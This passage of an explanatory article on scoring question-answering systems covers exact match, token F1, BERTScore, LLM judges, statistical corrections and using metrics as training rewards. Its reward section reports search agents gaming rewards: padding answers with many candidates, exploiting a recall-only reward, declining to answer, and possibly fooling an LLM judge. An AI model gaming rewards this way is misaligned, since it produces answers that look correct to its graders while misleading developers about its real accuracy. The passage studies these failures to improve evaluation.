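Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small models that seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance when tested on more problems. A system that gets each token right half the time gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers entirely right, so on 300 questions it would score 0 about three times in four.

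Tokens in an answer are not independent. A system that starts an answer correctly is more likely to finish it correctly, so exact match usually falls less steeply with answer length than p^L, the rate expected if each of L tokens were independently correct with probability p.

Other researchers dispute how much the metric explains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the idea of sudden jumps, had already checked three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and it reported a jump under every one of them. Partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, for which the answer 2724 is only one token away from the correct one but wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit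 distance agreed poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

For question answering, the choice depends on how useful a partly correct answer is. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and exact match gives it a score of zero. But if a ten-item list with one missing item is still useful, the 35% in the table makes the system look much worse than it is. Either way, an average over short and long references depends heavily on how many long ones the dataset has.

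### Chance differences between averages

A dataset is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, so another sample would give a somewhat different average. For a metric that returns 1 or 0, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

where a is now the average score and n the number of questions. With 300 questions and an average of 50%, the margin is 5.7 points either way. It is 3.4 points at 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

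The margin of error is larger for the difference between two systems than for one system's average. If two systems each average near 50% on 300 questions and their scores are treated as independent samples, the averages have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On FreshQA, containment match gave GPT-3.5 a 6-point lead over Mixtral, which is within the margin of 6.6 points, so chance may have contributed to it. But people gave Mixtral a 15-point lead, which is far outside the margin, so GPT-3.5 cannot plausibly be the better system.

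The margin of error for raw BERTScore is small, but it matters just as much. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 300 questions has a margin of 0.006. In the earlier example, a ten-point change in accuracy moved the average by the same amount.

Systems that answer the same questions allow a sharper comparison, because the researcher can ignore the questions on which they do equally well. McNemar's test does this for metrics that return 1 or 0. If b is the number of questions that only system A gets right and c the number that only system B gets right,

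z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For equally good systems, z falls outside ±1.96 only about one time in twenty. Suppose that A gets 180 of 300 questions right and B gets 165. If b is 25 and c is 10, z is 2.5 and the difference is probably real. If b is 60 and c is 45, z is 1.5 and the difference could well be due to chance. The averages are 60% and 55% in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which case applies unless the paper reports b and c.

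BERTScore needs a different test because its scores are continuous. A paired permutation test swaps the two systems' scores on a random subset of questions, recalculates the difference between the averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The original difference is unlikely to be due to chance if few of the shuffles produce one as large.

These methods account only for chance. A larger dataset or a paired test can show very reliably that one system has a higher exact match score, even if that system is less accurate. Containment match would probably still rank Mixtral below GPT-3.5 even if FreshQA had 30,000 questions.

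### When the errors cancel

Averages of exact match can still rank systems correctly. On HotpotQA and AmbigQA, containment match ranked the five systems in Badshah and Sajjad's paper in the same order as people did. It accepted between 53% and 67% of each system's correct answers on HotpotQA, and between 61% and 69% on AmbigQA. The shares varied more on FreshQA, from 19% to 37%.

Errors are most likely to cancel when a single model writes all the answers. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) studied whether extra passages can hurt a system that reads retrieved text before it answers. The system's exact match score with 100 passages was about ten points lower than it would have been if the system could always stop adding passages at a point where its answer was right.

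They then had two language models decide which of the rejected answers meant the same as a reference. With 100 passages, the system's accuracy was 52.0% by exact match, 60.9% when Anthropic's Claude 2 judged the rejected answers, and 77.6% when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did. The two models' results differed by almost 17 points, but with either model the gap between the two conditions was still about nine points.

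Errors cancelled out in the averages, but the scores for individual answers were still unreliable. Oh and Thorne read 100 cases in which an extra passage had apparently turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 51 of them the new answer was also acceptable, for example because it used another spelling or named a different actor who had played the same character.

Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found an even clearer case. They studied QAEval, a metric that scores summaries. A program writes questions from a reference summary, a question answering model answers them from the summary being scored, and the score is the average over the answers. QAEval therefore needs a way to compare each answer with the expected one.

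They tried exact match, token F1, BERTScore and LERC, a metric trained on the MOCHA ratings. They measured each method's accuracy on 200 hand-labelled pairs of answers, and then how well the resulting summary scores agreed with experts. The table gives the results on summaries from a 2008 competition with 58 systems. The last two columns are Kendall's tau.

| Method | Right about single answers | Agreement with experts on systems | Agreement with experts on single summaries |
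|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 64.5% | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Token F1 | 84.0% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| LERC | 85.0% | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Exact match was by far the worst at judging single answers and also the worst at judging single summaries. But its ranking of the systems agreed with the experts at least as well as the other metrics' rankings did, though its lead over BERTScore and LERC could be chance. Deutsch and Roth suspect that exact match does better on systems than on single summaries because a system's score averages over many more answers, which evens out the noise.

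Scoring errors are also more likely to cancel out in this set-up because the same model answers the questions about every summary, so no system has a wordier style of answering than another. On a leaderboard of chat models, each model writes its own answers, and some may be wordier than others. Exact match is therefore safer for comparing two versions of one system than for comparing systems from different developers.

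When Deutsch and Roth accepted every answer the model gave to questions it judged answerable, tau for systems was still fairly high, at 0.63. In this test, much of the information came from whether a summary contained an answer at all, so a good ranking does not show that exact match scored the answers accurately.

### Correcting the average

If people label a sample of answers, a researcher can estimate the two rates and solve the averaging equation for a:

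a = (average − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It dates from 1978, when it was used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Several recent papers apply it to LLM judges, and the algebra is the same for exact match or for BERTScore with a threshold. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the averaging equation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the labelled answers that shortens the interval.

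Suppose a metric accepts 44% of a system's 5,000 answers. People label 200 of the answers and find 110 correct and 90 wrong. The metric accepts 77 of the correct ones (0.70) and 9 of the wrong ones (0.10). The corrected accuracy is (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 56.7%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. With the rates for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a 2-point error in the average becomes a 3-point error in the corrected accuracy for containment match and a 7-point error for BERTScore. With the rates for Mistral on TriviaQA, the same error becomes 11 points for BERTScore. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method also assumes the metric does better than random guessing, that is, that TPR exceeds FPR.

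Both rates need enough labels to estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue, using an LLM judge that people had tested on a labelled sample. For Amazon products, the correction gave plausible rates of 44.4% to 65.4%. For films, the labelled sample contained only three items missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. Similarly, if a question-answering metric is tested on only three wrong answers and accepts one, its estimated false positive rate is 33%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

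Labelling only one system's answers and using its rates to correct the other systems' scores saves money, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that this works only if every system has the same rates. On FreshQA the rates differed. If a researcher had used containment match's TPR on GPT-3.5's answers, about 35%, for the other systems, the corrected accuracy would have been 53% for Mixtral, whose true accuracy was 86%, and 90% for DeepSeek, whose true accuracy was 84%. Using the same rates for every system also leaves their order unchanged, so the correction cannot fix a wrong ranking.

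A method called PPI++ avoids the division. It starts from the human labels and uses the metric only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

a = (human average on the sample) + λ × (metric average on all answers − metric average on the sample)

The metric's weight, λ, is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. If people accept 55% of the sample, while the metric accepts 36% of the sample and 38% of all the answers, then λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 56%. If the metric is unrelated to the human labels, λ is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the human average. The formula also works on raw BERTScores, so it needs no threshold, but it requires human labels for each system's own answers.

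The benefit depends on how closely the metric follows the human labels. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, combining 200 human labels with containment match on a much larger set of answers would give an estimate as precise as about 350 human labels alone. Using BERTScore's verdicts instead of containment match would be equivalent to about 230.

Exact match allows a simpler correction, because nearly everything it accepts is correct. People need to label only a sample of the answers that it rejected:

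a = average + (1 − average) × (share of rejected answers that are correct)

For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, containment match accepted 33.7% of the answers, and 30.7% of the rejected ones were correct, so a is 0.337 + 0.663 × 0.307 = 0.54. Labelling 200 answers from a large dataset with these rates would give a margin of error of about 4 points if all 200 came from the rejected answers, and about 7 points if they were drawn at random from all answers.

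## Using the scores as correctness labels or training rewards

Errors in scoring individual answers can cancel out in an average. They do more damage when a researcher relies on each answer's score, either to test whether a model's confidence was justified or to train the model to give more answers like those that scored well.

### Confidence and AUROC

A confidence measure gives each answer a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be correct. The simplest is the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Others use the model's stated confidence, or how much several sampled answers to the same question agree. With a good measure, a user could reject the answers that are probably wrong.

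Researchers often compare these confidence measures by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Zhang and colleagues also used to test BERTScore on paraphrases. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless measure gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

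If exact match supplies the labels and rejects the correct answer that had confidence 0.9 because the model wrote a full sentence, AUROC falls to 3/6, or 0.50. If it had instead rejected the correct answer that had confidence 0.4, AUROC would have risen to 1, so a single wrong label can make the same confidence scores look useless or perfect, depending on which answer gets it.

### When wrong labels change a ranking

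In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out when such errors matter. Let p be the share of accepted answers that are correct and q the share of rejected answers that are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's confidence, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

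For GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers in Badshah and Sajjad's data, containment match has p = 1 and q = 0.69, so a measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.71. BERTScore's labels have p = 0.63 and q = 0.82, so the same measure would appear to have 0.63. Both sets of labels make every measure look worse than it is, but they don't change the order of the measures.

The order can change when the errors are related to confidence, and answer length often links the two. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has 0.35. Many metrics also give long answers low scores, whether or not they are correct. Answer probability then appears to predict correctness partly because it is related to length.

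Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. They also tried answer length as a confidence measure. It competed well with the others when the labels came from string overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when they came from an LLM judge or from AlignScore, a model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.

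Those two methods also agreed best with human raters. Four raters judged each of 450 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had given to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. A rule that accepts any answer containing all the reference's words in the same order, with or without other words between them, had the next-best agreement. This rule is insensitive to length, but an answer that lists several candidates can pass it.

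### What a BERTScore threshold of 0.8 implies

Santilli and colleagues set the BERTScore threshold at 0.8 because that value agreed best with their raters. That agreement is somewhat inflated because they used the same labels to choose the threshold and to test it. Small changes in the threshold made a large difference, and the best value varied between datasets.

This is a better procedure than that of Wang and colleagues and of Badshah and Sajjad, who used a threshold of 0.5 without tuning it against human labels. A researcher can reuse the procedure but not the 0.8 threshold, because raw scores depend on the encoder and the paper describes its encoder only as a pretrained BERT model. A raw score of 0.8 is below the average for unrelated sentences with the default English encoder (about 0.83) but far above it with multilingual BERT (about 0.61).

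### How poor labels demote the best confidence measure

Ilia and Aziz found in their survey that few researchers in this field check their automatic labels against human judgments. Of the 67 papers they surveyed, 26 used an LLM judge, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or approximate string matching and 11 used semantic similarity. Four used BERTScore.

Ilia and Aziz then had four small models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. A person labelled every answer. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC using the human labels, then again using the labels from each automatic method. They called an automatic method good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7 and poor if it was below 0.3.

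For the larger Llama model on TriviaQA, exact match was one of the methods that performed poorly. The version tested only lowercases and trims the strings, so "Paris." does not match "Paris". The two LLM judges performed well. The other methods depended heavily on their thresholds. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share, was mediocre with a threshold of 0.3 and good with 0.1. Semantic similarity methods, which include BERTScore, did well only at some thresholds.

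The next table shows how the best confidence measure ranked in four of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The ranks run from 1 to 7 and are averages over all the poor methods.

| Questions and model | Best measure by human labels | AUROC, human labels | AUROC, good methods | AUROC, poor methods | Rank, poor methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Confidence the model states when asked | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 4.4 |
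| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Share of sampled answers that do not contradict the answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous), Llama 8B | Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 6.4 |
| AmbigQA (unambiguous), Llama 3B | Answer probability, adjusted for length | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.2 |

In nine of the 12 combinations, the best measure had an average rank no worse than 2.3 under the good methods, but between 4.4 and 6.4 under the poor ones. In the other three, the best measure was the answer's probability, with or without an adjustment for length. It stayed near the top under the poor methods, and its AUROC rose. The rise may have occurred because short, conventional answers have both a high probability and a good chance of matching a reference string.

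Poor labels can also make a bad measure look excellent. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, the worst measure was the entropy of the sampled answers, which is low when the model keeps giving the same answer. Its AUROC was 0.67 with human labels but averaged 0.96 with labels from poor methods, which usually ranked it first or second. The small number of accepted answers probably contributed. If nearly everything a method accepts is correct, an F1 below 0.3 means it accepts fewer than 18% of the correct answers. Each combination had only 100 answers, so the AUROC would compare at most 17 accepted answers with all the rest.

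A labelling method with a high F1 can still rank confidence measures unreliably. Among methods with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others because their errors fell on different answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend using a human-labelled sample to rerun the comparison of confidence measures as well as to score the labelling method. They found that a small sample was enough to tell good methods from poor ones.

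### Rewards for search agents

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a training question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the better-rewarded ones more likely. When the reward comes from a metric, the metric's mistakes affect what the model learns to write.

Since 2025, many researchers have trained search agents in this way. A search agent alternates between writing search queries and reading the results until it gives a short final answer, which the program compares with the reference. The rewards of two early systems appear in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* by Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026). Search-R1 rewards only an exact match. ReSearch uses token F1, and gives 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with the reference but has the right format. Token F1 had become close to standard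 by February 2026, according to Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*

### Padded and terse answers

A reward that ignores extra words encourages padding. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with containment match, exact match or token F1 as the reward. The model trained with containment match often wrote long responses that included the correct answer among irrelevant material. Exact match led to shorter responses than either of the other rewards.

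In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also saw very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, and they switched the reward to token F1. They call the original reward exact match, but strict exact match gives 0 to any answer with extra words, so the behaviour they describe fits containment match better.

Length penalties leave room for the same trick. In *MaskSearch* (2025), Wu, Guan and colleagues first rewarded only the recall part of token F1, which extra words cannot lower, and the model exploited this. They then tried subtracting a penalty when the answer was more than eight times as long as the reference. The penalty grows by 0.2 with each further doubling, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the reference is a single word, a model can name eight one-word candidates without penalty. Their final system uses an LLM judge instead.

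Token F1 limits padding because extra words lower precision, but it is still more tolerant than exact match. Early in training, the model that Xu and colleagues trained with token F1 gave answers about 18% longer on average than the model they trained with exact match.

### Exact match against token F1

The reward that produced the better agent differed between experiments. The table gives average exact match scores on test questions, in per cent. The studies used different datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

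| Study | Model size (parameters) | Exact match reward | Token F1 reward | Token F1 with an added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7 billion | 36.3 | 53.0 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 billion | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 billion | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8 billion | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

Training with token F1 as the reward gave better results than training with exact match in the first and last rows, even though the models were tested on exact match. Most of the large gap in the first row comes from two of the three datasets, and on HotpotQA the gap was only three points.

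Jayadas and colleagues propose an explanation based on their training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each question, five in their case, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all five responses to a question get a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns almost nothing from that question. Early in training, about 4.6% of responses matched exactly. If every question had that match rate, all five responses would fail on about 79% of questions. Token F1 can still give a partly right answer a higher reward than a completely wrong one.

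They did not record how often whole groups scored the same, so this remains a hypothesis. Exact match came last in each of their three training runs after equal amounts of training. Two of the three continued longer, and in one of those exact match overtook token F1 plus 0.1 for correct format, so it may only be slower to start. Exact match also seems to make the agent less likely to finish, rather than less accurate when it answers. On questions that need several searches, the agent trained with exact match stopped without an answer 22.8% of the time, against 12.7% with token F1 and 5.0% with token F1 plus 0.1 for correct format. When it did finish after two searches, the most common best case for all three agents, it was slightly more accurate than the others.

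Xu and colleagues found that agents trained with token F1 sometimes stopped answering altogether, since giving no answer earned the same 0 as a wrong one. Accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. Subtracting 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering fixed the problem, and token F1 then worked better than exact match as a reward. R1-Searcher subtracts 2 points for a badly formatted response, which may have kept its agents from doing the same. But such penalties can't fully explain why agents keep answering, because Jayadas and colleagues used plain token F1 without one and their agents still answered.

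A rising reward does not always mean more correct answers. In one run by Jayadas and colleagues, the version that gave 0.1 for correct format reached the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches (20.5%). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, reports that an agent's token F1 can also rise through better guessing. The agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, and searched without using what it found.

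Adding a reward for search behaviour reintroduces the metric's errors in another form. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unnecessary searches, but only when token F1 is exactly 1. A correct answer worded differently from the reference therefore avoids the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, it can receive a higher reward than an answer that repeats the reference.

For long answers, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) reports competitive results from training agents with token F1 and a format reward. But it also evaluated the agents with token F1, so the results cannot show whether their answers were more often correct or only closer in wording to the references.

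### Embedding similarity and LLM judges as rewards

Embedding similarity is much rarer as a reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one system with a semantic similarity reward, Visual-ARFT, which uses it to reward the agent's search, not its final answer. Jayadas and colleagues include a semantic similarity reward among the options that still need testing.

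One risk is that the GRPO formula can amplify a small scoring error. Suppose a group contains only the two answers from the running example, with BERTScores of 0.816 for "School of Medicine at Harvard" and 0.883 for "Harvard Law School". Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1, so training would make the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Rescaling BERTScore would not change these advantages, because the formula cancels any linear adjustment. Token F1 gives the same advantages, since it also scores the wrong answer higher. Exact match gives both answers 0, so the model learns nothing from either.

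An LLM judge can tell the two schools apart. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced a token F1 reward with verdicts from Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the agent improved substantially. Together with three other changes, the new reward raised the share of correct answers on 1,176 test questions from 61.4% to 71.1%.

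A larger Gemini model graded the test and agreed with the smaller training judge on 97.6% of verdicts, so an agent that learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes might have fooled the larger model too. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the larger model's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, so any such effect is unlikely to be large.
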